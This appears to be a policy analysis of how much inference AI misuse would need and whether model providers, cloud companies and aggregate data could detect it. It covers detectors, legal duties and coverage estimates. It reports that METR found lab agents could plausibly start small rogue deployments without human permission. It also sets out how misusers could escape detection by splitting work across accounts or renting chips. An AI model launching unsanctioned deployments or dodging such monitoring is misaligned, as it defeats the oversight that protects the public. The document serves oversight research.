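Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a series of conversations. A hundred conversations of 20,000 tokens each total 2 million tokens and cost about $2. Google's APIs process 2 million tokens in four thousandths of a second.

A larger token budget might not make the advice much better. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Biological advice is probably closer to HealthBench than to programming, since a model can't test a laboratory procedure by itself. Token volume therefore gives almost no warning of this kind of misuse, so any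 warning has to come from the content of the requests or from outside the AI system.

### Cyber operations

An attack on a computer network takes many more tokens, because the agent has to explore, try things and recover from mistakes. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time the task would take a skilled person. By its rough figures, which are orders of magnitude at best, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions. AISI also fitted a curve to the data with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a 40-hour task needs at most 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, far less than the roughly million-fold increase in the rough figures.

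Individual tests give firmer numbers. No model got through AISI's simulated network The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens. An expert would take about 20 hours, so the models needed at least 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. In a test by Epoch AI, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software that would have taken an engineer weeks. If that means three working weeks, the model used up to about 8 million tokens per hour of human work.

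AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. That is at most 333 million tokens per success. At the same success rate, an attacker would need nine attempts, or up to 900 million tokens, for a 95% chance of at least one success. The test network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real target could take more attempts or stop the attack altogether.

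AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost of the runs.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
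| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models cost $10 to $11 an hour, so nearly all of the saving came from finishing sooner. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A member of the public would meet refusals and might need more attempts and accounts to get the same result.

AISI tested a real system, its own computing environment. It found a serious flaw, since repaired, that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. One model found the flaw for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Those sums exclude the time of the experienced engineers who had to separate the important findings from the noise in part of the project. Skilled people may well cost a criminal group more than tokens do.

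Ten skilled people running a six-month campaign would put in about 10,000 hours. At 1.5 to 8 million tokens an hour, agents doing the same work would use 15 to 80 billion tokens and cost $15,000 to $80,000. These estimates assume that agents can do all of the work, which the tests don't establish.

### Persuasion, fraud and other mass misuse

For persuasion and fraud, the amount of inference needed depends more on the number of targets than on the difficulty of the task. A false news story takes only a few thousand tokens to write, however many people read it, because it can be copied through social networks. The number of tokens grows with the audience only when the model writes something different for each person, as in a romance scam.

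If a model generates 10,000 tokens for each of a million people, enough for about 50 short messages each, and processes eight prompt tokens for each token it generates, the total is 90 billion tokens and costs about $90,000. For 100 million people, it is 9 trillion tokens and $9 million. Epoch AI estimates that a full GB200 rack can generate 400,000 tokens a second, so one rack could in principle write the messages for all 100 million people in about a month.

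Published cases usually give the number of targets rather than tokens, so token use has to be estimated. Hackers used Claude to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and similar secrets, according to *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026). If Claude had read 10,000 tokens from each app, the search would have taken 18 billion tokens. It would have taken far fewer if ordinary software did most of the searching. At 2,000 tokens each, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would amount to 26 billion tokens, which Google's APIs process in under a minute.

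Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including cyber operations, influence campaigns, fraud and biological misuse. Only one case involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model without permission. This suggests that serious misuse doesn't need the best model available, but the evidence is weak because Anthropic chose the most notable cases from those it had caught, and the strongest models were on sale for only part of the period.

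### Populations of agents

Large numbers of autonomous agents running at once would use the most inference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) lists the ability to run many copies in parallel among the advantages that could make such agents dangerous.

Epoch AI's estimates of what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce imply that one H100e can generate about 2,500 output tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts and 63 with 128,000-token prompts. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, one H100e supports about 50 agents with the shorter prompts or 1.25 with the longer ones. A thousand H100e could therefore run from 1,250 to 50,000 agents.

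An agent that nobody pays for would have to cover its own computing costs. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, an agent with a long memory needs about $1.20 of computing an hour, or $10,500 a year. This is low compared with most wages in rich countries, so an agent that could reliably do paid work could support itself if it had a way to get paid and someone willing to rent it chips.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, examined the related possibility that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

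The table puts all the cases on one scale. The first, fourth, fifth and last rows rest on illustrative assumptions.

| Misuse | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million | Equivalent Google API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, 100 conversations | 2 million | $2 | 0.004 seconds |
| One success against The Last Ones | up to 333 million | up to $333 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10,000 hours of skilled cyber work | 15 to 80 billion | $15,000 to $80,000 | 0.5 to 2.5 minutes |
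| Separate conversations with 1 million people | 90 billion | $90,000 | 3 minutes |
| Separate conversations with 100 million people | 9 trillion | $9 million | 5 hours |
| A million agents for a year | 14 quadrillion | $14 billion | 10 months |

### Two comparisons with the totals

$10,000 would pay for about 60 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy. Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16,956 million, so a customer who spent $10,000 with the company contributed:

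$$\frac{10{,}000}{16{,}956{,}000{,}000} = 0.00006\%$$

Anthropic takes in that much every five seconds. It reports revenue to the nearest million dollars, which is a hundred times what the customer spends. Revenue growth would hide the customer's spending even in exact daily figures. Revenue was $11,555 million in the second quarter, which means that each day's revenue was on average about $600,000 higher than the previous day's.

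A thousand H100s are a much larger resource, but they are only 0.006% of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025. If that stock triples in 2026, it will grow by a thousand H100e about every 16 minutes. With their surrounding equipment, a thousand H100s draw about 1.45 megawatts, while OpenAI states its capacity to the nearest 100 megawatts. At $1.50 an hour per chip, renting them costs $3.3 million a quarter, or 0.03% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter.

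### What one account can reveal

Whether the same amounts stand out on one customer's bill depends on how much that customer usually spends. A student who suddenly spends $10,000 is unusual, and a provider could find the account with a simple spending alert. A company that spends $10 million a year would have to notice that an extra $10,000 had raised its quarterly bill by 0.4%. Anthropic had about 250 customers above $10 million in the year to September 2026, and more than 1,900 above $1 million. Since 11,900 customers spend at least $100,000 a year, there are probably many thousands who spend a much smaller $10,000 a quarter.

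A thousand H100s are easier to notice. They cost $13 million a year to rent, and a customer spending that much with Anthropic would be among its largest. At a specialised cloud company with the equivalent of 57,000 H100s, they would be nearly 2% of the fleet. The company would know who was renting them but might not know what they were being used for.

Large use can still go unnoticed if the customer is known for it. In March 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use an account, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR (2026) explains that its staff were accustomed to heavy use and to error messages that often meant nothing. METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Because the developer had given METR the credits for free, the theft would not have added to METR's bills or the developer's revenue. An attacker can also spread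 the work over many accounts so that each one looks ordinary.

### The scale that would show in aggregate data

Observers can detect a deployment from a total, such as a company's revenue, only if the deployment is larger than the error in their prediction of that total. If analysts could predict Anthropic's quarterly revenue to within 5%, which is optimistic for a company that grew 47% in one quarter, an unexplained customer would have to spend about $850 million that quarter to stand out. Conversations with 100 million people would cost about a hundredth of that.

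The count of chips is less precise. Estimates of the number operating at the end of 2025 range from 12 to 16 million H100e, depending only on the assumed installation time. Even if researchers could narrow the error to 1%, a deployment would need 160,000 H100e to be visible in the count. That many chips would require about 180 megawatts of power and cost $2.1 billion a year to rent.

Chip smuggling is a practical test of what aggregate data can detect. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records suggests that a flow of several hundred thousand H100e can show up in such data, but the high end of Epoch AI's estimate of the amount smuggled is still more than five times the low end.

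Of the misuses in the table, only the million agents with long memories would be visible in the global figures. They would need about 800,000 H100e, or 5% of the chips operating at the end of 2025. With short memories, a million agents could run on 20,000 H100e, too few to be visible. A population of agents that started on 1,000 H100e and doubled every month would take more than seven months to reach the threshold of 160,000 H100e, and could by then include 200,000 agents or more.

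A single large site would be noticeable much earlier, because a 180-megawatt load needs a grid connection, permits and a building that shows up in satellite images. But agents don't have to run in one place, and the same load spread over fifty rented clusters would average less than 4 megawatts per cluster. A regulator would be more likely to find the agents by comparing customer records from several cloud companies than by studying national electricity use.

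### Whether serious misuse will stay expensive

Ord's argument about heavy inference is the main reason to expect high costs. If he is right, the first systems to match human workers may cost more to run than those workers earn, and users with more money could buy better answers. The most dangerous capabilities would then be available mainly to states and rich organisations, at least at first.

METR has some evidence that difficult work remains expensive. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which human labour becomes better value than an AI agent. The Decoder describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents did well on small budgets but fell behind as budgets and difficulty grew. METR (2026) notes that the method measures only agents working alone, and that people assisted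 by AI could do much better. People directed most of the operations in Anthropic's report, so METR's comparison may overstate the cost of serious misuse.

Defenders can also increase the amount of inference an attack needs. Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's argument that to secure a system, its owner must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them. Large companies may be able to afford that, but a small hospital or a water utility probably can't, and attackers can choose the weaker target.

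AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest that costs are falling, since the median cost fell by more than half from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Trends in the price per token don't capture the earlier step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which made a previously impossible task affordable. AISI also expects more users to be able to afford the largest token budgets as prices fall.

Both sides may be right about different tasks, since the hardest new capability could be expensive when it first appears and cheap a year later. But even an expensive task would probably be hard to see in aggregate data. A task that cost a thousand times as much as the median run against Zero Energy would cost $168,000, or 0.001% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter. At 100,000 times, the multiplier Ord uses for a few important tasks, it would cost $16.8 million, or 0.1%.

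Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, and the price of a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year. If both trends continued, the same misuse's share of revenue would fall to about a fortieth of its initial level after a year. If revenue instead grew at the third quarter's slower rate of 47% a quarter, the share would fall to about a fifteenth.

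## Checking what each provider can see

Most serious misuse would be too small to show up in aggregate figures, so detecting it depends on the records of the companies that handle it. OpenAI can read a prompt sent to ChatGPT because its own systems have to process the text. Companies further from the request know less:

| Company | What it normally knows | What it normally doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
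| Model provider | Account holder, payment, prompts, answers, token counts | Which person is behind a business customer's request |
| Cloud company renting out chips | Customer, payment, chip type and hours, network traffic, power | The model, the prompts and the answers |
| Chip seller | Buyer, quantity, price | Later owners and what they run |

The middle row comes from Heim and colleagues, who read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and conducted six interviews with providers. A customer can give a false name or hide its location, but it can't easily misstate how many chips it rents or for how long, because the company measures both for billing. Many companies also record how busy each chip is, though this is difficult on "bare metal" servers, where the customer controls all the software.

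A cloud company that sells access to models, as Amazon does through Bedrock, belongs in the first row. Sometimes two companies can read the same request. Ansari notes that when customers send pictures to Claude through Google's cloud, Google runs its own filter for suspected child abuse images in addition to Anthropic's filters. For some of the most capable Claude models, Google also logs prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's retention rules.

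### Retention, resale and encryption

OpenAI keeps API logs for 30 days by default to investigate abuse. Customers can apply to have their content left out of those logs, or to have nothing stored at all. Google keeps logs for 90 days as standard. Even under a zero-retention agreement, a provider can run an automatic filter while it processes a request, because the model needs the readable text, but it can't review that text later. If a provider discovered a six-month hacking campaign on its last day, a 30-day log would cover a sixth of the campaign and a 90-day log about half. With no log, the provider would have little more than account details and token counts.

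Resale hides users' identities from the model provider. A software firm that builds its product on Claude may send thousands of users' requests through one account. Anthropic can read every prompt, but it may be unable to tell which ones came from the same person, and only the firm can identify that person. A router such as OpenRouter can add another company to the chain. Companies also resell chips and cloud capacity in this way.

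Encryption matters most for limiting what the cloud company can see. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data in a protected area of the processor that the machine's owner can't read, and lets the processor issue a signed statement of what software is running there. Nvidia's H100 supports this. None of the four providers in Ansari's review offered it through their inference APIs, so they can still read what customers send. Someone who rents chips to run an open-weight model could use confidential computing to protect prompts from a host willing to break its own rules to read them.

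Heim and colleagues see the same technology as an aid to oversight, because a customer could use it to prove one fact, such as the result of a safety test, without revealing anything else. But a customer with something to hide would use only the encryption, unless the host or the law required the proof as a condition of renting the chips.

### Four roles for cloud companies

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for companies that supply computing power. As securers, the companies would protect models and data from theft. As record-keepers, they would store information about customers and their chip use, partly so that investigators could trace responsibility after an incident. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is and whether its work matches what it has declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who broke the rules.

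The companies already do much of this for commercial reasons. They keep detailed records and close the accounts of customers who break their terms. Heim and colleagues also think companies could probably identify their largest customers reliably and recognise large training or inference jobs. But without access to a customer's code or data, a cloud company can't block a particular model or check what data the customer used.

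The proposal was designed with very large customers in mind. The American reporting threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues put that at around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days, but the 34% utilisation they assume and the peak speed used earlier to cost training runs give about 38,000. Few customers rent that much in either case, so a cloud company could ignore almost everyone else and investigate the rest thoroughly, as banks do with high-risk clients. But a customer can run Kimi K3 on a single server with eight chips. The threshold would have to fall by a factor of nearly 5,000 to catch that customer, and cloud companies would then have to investigate many ordinary businesses.

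Inference is also much easier than training to split between companies. To stay below a threshold set just above current models, a developer whose next model needed ten times as much compute would have to divide the training among more than ten cloud companies. Heim and colleagues consider this very hard, and even harder to do unnoticed. Separate inference tasks don't need to exchange results, so a user can spread them over ten accounts with almost no loss in performance. Cloud companies could compare records to find such a customer, but they would be matching thousands of small accounts instead of a few enormous ones, and sharing customer data raises privacy and antitrust problems.

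Checking identity is harder for the same reason. The checks Heim and colleagues describe for large customers can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners. Nobody will commission one for a customer who spends $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the simulated network Zero Energy. Ansari points out that inference arrives as many small requests, often generated by programs, and that nobody has worked out how to apply customer checks designed for long training jobs to these requests.

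Model providers have one control suited to small customers, the rate limit. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute. If every token counted towards the limit, the roughly 333 million tokens that Mythos Preview needed per success against The Last Ones would take almost eight days. The top tier allowed up to 10 million a minute, enough to finish in 33 minutes. But these limits rise mostly with a customer's payment history, and a customer reaches OpenAI's highest standard tier after paying $1,000.

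Record-keeping and the power to close accounts carry over to inference best, since neither depends on the customer being large. Model providers can also respond more precisely than companies that rent out chips. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list the options in *Deployment corrections*: block particular users, slow down requests, filter answers or remove a feature, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model. In their example, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, learns from journalists rather than its own logs that people are using the model for a political destabilisation campaign, and restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers such as emergency services. They also warn that these measures are largely unenforceable once a developer has released a model's weights.

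The scheme is weakest where the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm, as at Google. For those cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections, stricter rules on the company, or direct inspection by the regulator.

### Telling training from serving

A cloud company can't read its tenants' work, but it may be able to tell what kind of work it is. This is called workload classification. The simplest version uses the order itself, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them probably intends to train a large model. The next step is to look at how the chips behave:

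| Signal | Large training run | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the chips | Fairly constant | Rises and falls with requests |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, in regular patterns | Usually lighter |
| Traffic to the internet | Little during the run | Continual |
| Power draw | A regular cycle, about once a second | Irregular |
| The model's parameters | Change throughout | Stay the same |

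The last signal would be the most direct, but Heim and colleagues say that cloud companies can't currently observe it.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well basic GPU readings can identify training. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and recorded nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the content of the work. A program trained on these readings identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a job was training. On the hardest disguised jobs, which were of a kind absent from the program's training data, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

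Even the good result would produce many false alarms, because 3.06% of the jobs that weren't training set off the detector. Suppose a cloud company checked 1,000 clusters that were serving users and 10 that were training. At those rates it would flag nearly all of the 10, along with about 31 of the others, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The company could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but it might then miss some training. The tests also used at most eight data centre GPUs at a time, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

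These readings come from the chips, so a regulator has to trust that the operator hasn't tampered with them. A power meter outside the operator's control would avoid that. In April, Ansari (2026) noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. In October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) published some in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. A serving system adds and removes requests at every step, which makes any regular pattern in its power use less distinct.

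With a meter that took at least two readings a second, Kimpson and colleagues' method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid a run in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, and in small experiments, training with the disguise took nearly twice as much compute or more. However, all the power data were simulated, and the researchers had to assume how strongly the power used for serving fluctuates. Other loads with a cycle similar to training's also set off the detector.

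*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar result from recordings of real jobs. Its program first classifies jobs as AI or non-AI, then classifies the AI jobs as training or inference. It detected 94% to 100% of undisguised training.

These differences may not last. Much of a reinforcement-learning run is inference, which from outside would look much like serving customers. Some training methods let distant sites exchange results less often, which removes some of the traffic that identifies training. Ansari argues that mixture-of-experts models reduce the traffic that once made frontier inference recognisable, so it looks more like routine inference. Efficiency gains also reduce the compute that a capable model needs, so a detector tuned to today's signals will gradually miss more.

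Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would not identify misuse, because it would label both an agent attacking a hospital and the hospital's own chatbot as inference. Classification can support a rule about training, such as a treaty that restricts large training runs and permits inference, but for overseeing inference it gives a regulator little more than a list of places to ask further questions.

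A cloud company can't tell what a customer is doing from the amount of inference either. It can work out the most that the customer's chips could have produced, but by Epoch AI's figures, an eight-chip server equivalent to 20 H100s could generate from about 110 million to 4.3 billion tokens a day, depending on the length of the prompts. The higher figure would be enough for a serious hacking campaign or a busy customer-service department.

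### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 review is the broadest assessment of the available tools. It covers six ways of monitoring inference, seven ways of verifying claims about it and seven ways of enforcing rules. Ansari rated each for readiness on a four-point scale, mainly from the public documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter check of Amazon's:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
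|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | Needs two to three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research | Needs five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Exists only as an idea | 1 |

The 15 include token counts for each request, account identity, output filters, rate limits, restrictions on where inference runs and the power to suspend a customer. Ansari rates a technology as deployable if providers already sell or use it, which is a low bar. For example, monitoring a model's reasoning is rated deployable because three providers let customers see some form of that reasoning, but the displayed reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer.

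Most of the less mature mechanisms would let an outsider check a provider's statements. One is inference inside protected hardware, which is already available in cloud data centres but not through the inference APIs. Another is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which works for small models but is still far too slow and expensive for frontier ones.

Ansari then assessed how well each of the 20 mechanisms would work against four kinds of opponent: the model's developer, the organisation running it, an ordinary user, and someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards. Each opponent could have low, medium or high capability. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a capable state that runs the model itself, 17 were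 inadequate and three were only partly effective: protected hardware, signed records of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits.

That last finding isn't very surprising, because most of the mechanisms are features of a commercial service, and a state with its own chips and a downloaded model doesn't need the service. The partial rating for rate limits seems generous for the same reason. Ansari defends it by arguing that a state would still have to use commercial platforms to reach commercial scale, but the misuses discussed above mostly need far less than that. The results for users are more informative, because they concern people whose requests a provider receives. They suggest that providers' current controls deal reasonably well with amateurs and much less well with professionals.

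These ratings are all judgements, mostly made by one person. A second rater reassessed the readiness of seven mechanisms chosen at random, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. With only seven items, changing one rating would move the 0.74 figure by about 0.13. Nobody independently checked the ratings for different opponents, including the finding about states.

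### What the law requires

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to making cloud companies part of AI oversight. It required owners of very large computing clusters, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, to report them. It also directed the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained the largest models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule under which American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

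The revocation left part of the rule's legal basis in place, because the identity checks also rested on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers. But the rule was only proposed, so it isn't binding. In September 2026, Ansari's table of compute thresholds listed the 2023 order as revoked and showed no American replacement. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require cloud companies to identify their customers.

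The European Union regulates the developer more closely. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. As Ansari points out, the threshold doesn't count compute used for inference. The Act also doesn't require companies that only rent out chips to check who their customers are.

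European energy rules cover some much smaller sites. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for about 345 H100s, must report their power use and data traffic. A regulator could use those reports to find sites, but not to learn who was using them or for what.

Chinese law gives providers the most direct duties over users. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to check users' real identities for services such as internet access and messaging. Under rules on generative AI from August 2023, a provider that finds a customer using its service for illegal activity must also keep records, report to the authorities, and act against the customer, for example by restricting or ending the service. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply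 to a foreigner who downloads a Chinese model and runs it elsewhere.

None of these laws gives a regulator a general view of inference. The American proposal concerned customers' identities, the European duties depend on training, and the Chinese rules cover only services offered to the public in China.

### The privacy objection

Ansari compares inspecting individual requests to monitoring people's communications, which most legal systems restrict far more than financial reporting. A chatbot conversation may contain a medical history, a legal dispute or the draft of a newspaper investigation, while a bank's report on a large transfer contains a name and an amount. In Europe, the GDPR limits how companies may use personal data they collected for another purpose. It is unsettled whether this and other privacy laws allow inspection detailed enough for effective enforcement.

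Mistakes would also affect a lot of people. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, OpenAI would have 120,000 innocent people to investigate or report every week.

Governments could also use the system for other purposes. Heim and colleagues point out that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked, and that in 2022 American authorities used surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A country that suspects this kind of access may bar its citizens from sending requests through foreign providers, so those providers would see less.

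One reply is that oversight rarely needs to start with the text. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies keep high-level records, give governments anonymous totals, and report a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Investigators could get more detail with a warrant. Heim and colleagues add that their proposal affects few companies, and that privacy law protects companies' data less strictly than individuals'. This is a good answer for large training runs but a much weaker one for inference, where many customers are private individuals and often only the content would reveal misuse, such as getting advice on a weapon.

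A better reply for inference is that providers already run automatic filters on requests and keep logs to detect abuse, so the choice is mostly who may see the results and for how long. A provider could scan everything automatically, delete unflagged conversations after a short time, and keep only flagged ones for trained staff to review. Outsiders would learn of a case only if the staff found good reason for concern. This would still be surveillance, but narrower than giving a government the logs. It would miss campaigns whose separate requests all look harmless, because a provider can recognise those only by comparing requests over weeks.

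Confidential computing may eventually reduce the conflict. A filter could run inside the protected hardware next to the model and release only the conversations it flagged, and the hardware could give the customer proof that nothing else had left. Ansari expects bringing protected hardware to inference APIs to take two or three years. The filter would still make mistakes, and somebody would have to decide what it should flag.

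Stricter inspection could also drive customers away from model providers. A law firm that can't accept any logging, or a criminal, can rent a server and run an open-weight model on it. If many legitimate customers did this, those providers could no longer see their requests, and running a model privately would be less suspicious.

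## Combining the estimates into a judgement about chokepoints

High-stakes inference can take different routes, from the five companies that serve the leading closed models to a single rented server. How much of it a few chokepoints could oversee depends on which routes it takes and how often the company on each route would catch misuse.

### A formula for coverage

Let *s* be the share of high-stakes inference that takes a given route, and *p* the probability that the company on that route recognises misuse and acts in time to prevent harm. With *n* routes:

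$$\text{coverage} = s_1p_1 + s_2p_2 + \dots + s_np_n$$

This measure is stricter than counting the inference a company can observe, because the company also has to act. A company that handles 90% of high-stakes inference but catches 10% of the misuse adds only 9 percentage points.

*p* is easy to overestimate because several things must all go right. If a provider has a 95% chance of holding readable records, a 90% chance of recognising misuse in them and a 95% chance of acting in time, *p* is 81%. Nobody has published a measurement of *p*, so the values below are assumptions for a customer of moderate skill.

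| Route | *p* | Share, newest closed models only | Share, all capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model provider that keeps logs | 80% | 75% | 50% |
| Closed-model provider without logs, or reached through a reseller | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| Commercial host of an open-weight model | 30% | – | 20% |
| Rented chips | 5% | – | 10% |
| The user's own hardware | 0% | – | 5% |
| **Coverage** | | **72.5%** | **54%** |

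A closed-model provider that keeps no logs gets a lower *p* because it can't compare requests over time. The host of an open-weight model can read the prompts too, but may have to supply every safeguard itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. A company that rents out chips could look for unusual patterns of inference, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that misuse may not need enough compute to stand out.

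The middle column shows coverage if only the newest closed models can do serious harm and nobody has stolen their weights. Coverage is then high, at 72.5%. The right-hand column adds open-weight models capable enough to contribute to severe harm. Coverage falls to 54%, assuming that 15% of high-stakes inference runs on rented or privately owned chips, which is towards the top of the range estimated earlier for all private inference.

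Both results describe the average user. Someone who looks for the least observed route faces only the lowest *p* among the routes that offer a good enough model:

$$\text{coverage} = \min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n)$$

The chance of detection is 50% for someone who needs the newest closed model. If an open-weight model is enough, the chance is 5% for someone who rents a server and zero for someone who owns one. A regulator could therefore truthfully report 72.5% coverage of the newest models while a determined group with an adequate open model faced almost no risk of detection.

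Real users are a mixture. If a fraction *d* of high-stakes misuse comes from people who would find and use rented chips, and the rest follows the right-hand column, coverage is:

$$54\% \times (1-d) + 5\% \times d$$

This gives 44% when *d* is a fifth and about 30% when it is half. We can't estimate *d* from providers' reports of misuse, because those reports describe only the people who used a provider.

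### The case for duties on a few providers

Heim and colleagues argue for regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power, and their argument carries over quite well to model providers. They point out that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board, and banks keep records and act on suspicious transfers. Regulating a few large companies also avoids burdening everyone else.

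The formula supports this. If a new duty raises *p* by 20 points at the companies it covers, applying it to closed-model providers that keep logs would add 10 points to coverage of all capable models and 15 points to coverage of the newest ones. Applying it to the much larger number of companies that host open-weight models would add 4 points. It would also be harder to enforce on these hosts, since some are very small.

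Providers may get more than one chance to catch someone. A person who needs ten separate attempts, each with a 30% risk of detection, has a 97% chance of being caught at least once if the risks are independent. They usually aren't, because a trick that gets past a filter once will often get past it again.

One objection is that these duties mostly reach less dangerous people, since professionals can go elsewhere, including abroad. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Moving is a major project for the large customers they had in mind, but an API user may need only a new account and a few changed lines of code.

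How much this reply matters depends on whether the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of capability or from being ahead of everyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) draws this distinction for training. Each year it takes less compute to reach a given level, so that level becomes harder to govern. But as long as more compute keeps producing better models, the best ones will probably come from a few developers.

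The same distinction applies to misuse. If a hospital's network stays as it is, a model that can break into it today will still be able to next year, when many more people may have one. If the hospital uses the newest models to find and repair its weaknesses, last year's model may no longer be able to break in. The case for duties on a few providers assumes that the worst harms require models that only a few companies serve, so it is weak in the first situation and strong in the second.

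### Alexander's argument from efficient open models

Lee Alexander argues in *The efficiency shock in AI governance* (2026) that highly capable open-weight models make governance through compute chokepoints partly obsolete. In Ansari's summary, deployment no longer has to go through a few cloud companies, so rules for the largest clouds leave the use of open-weight models ungoverned.

The best evidence for this is that people can run a downloaded model without any involvement from its developer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on classified computers with no outside connection, no relationship with OpenAI and no usage policy to negotiate. A criminal group with suitable hardware can run them just as freely. AISI stresses that the developer's loss of control is permanent.

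Open weights also let a model spread further than its developer's own chips would allow. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own chips, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Limiting Moonshot's chip supply would then restrict the use of its models less than if only Moonshot could run them.

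Several facts weaken the argument without refuting it. Heavy inference is expensive, as Ord stresses, although a single important task may still be affordable. Kimi K3 is too large for most companies to run comfortably, which pushes ordinary users back towards big providers. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) says that Moonshot was discussing hosting with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August and wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

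If such deals moved half of the inference on commercially hosted open models to companies with a *p* of 80%, coverage of all capable models would rise from 54% to 59%. The deals would help with most users, but coverage of someone who chose rented chips, the user who worries Alexander most, would still be 5%.

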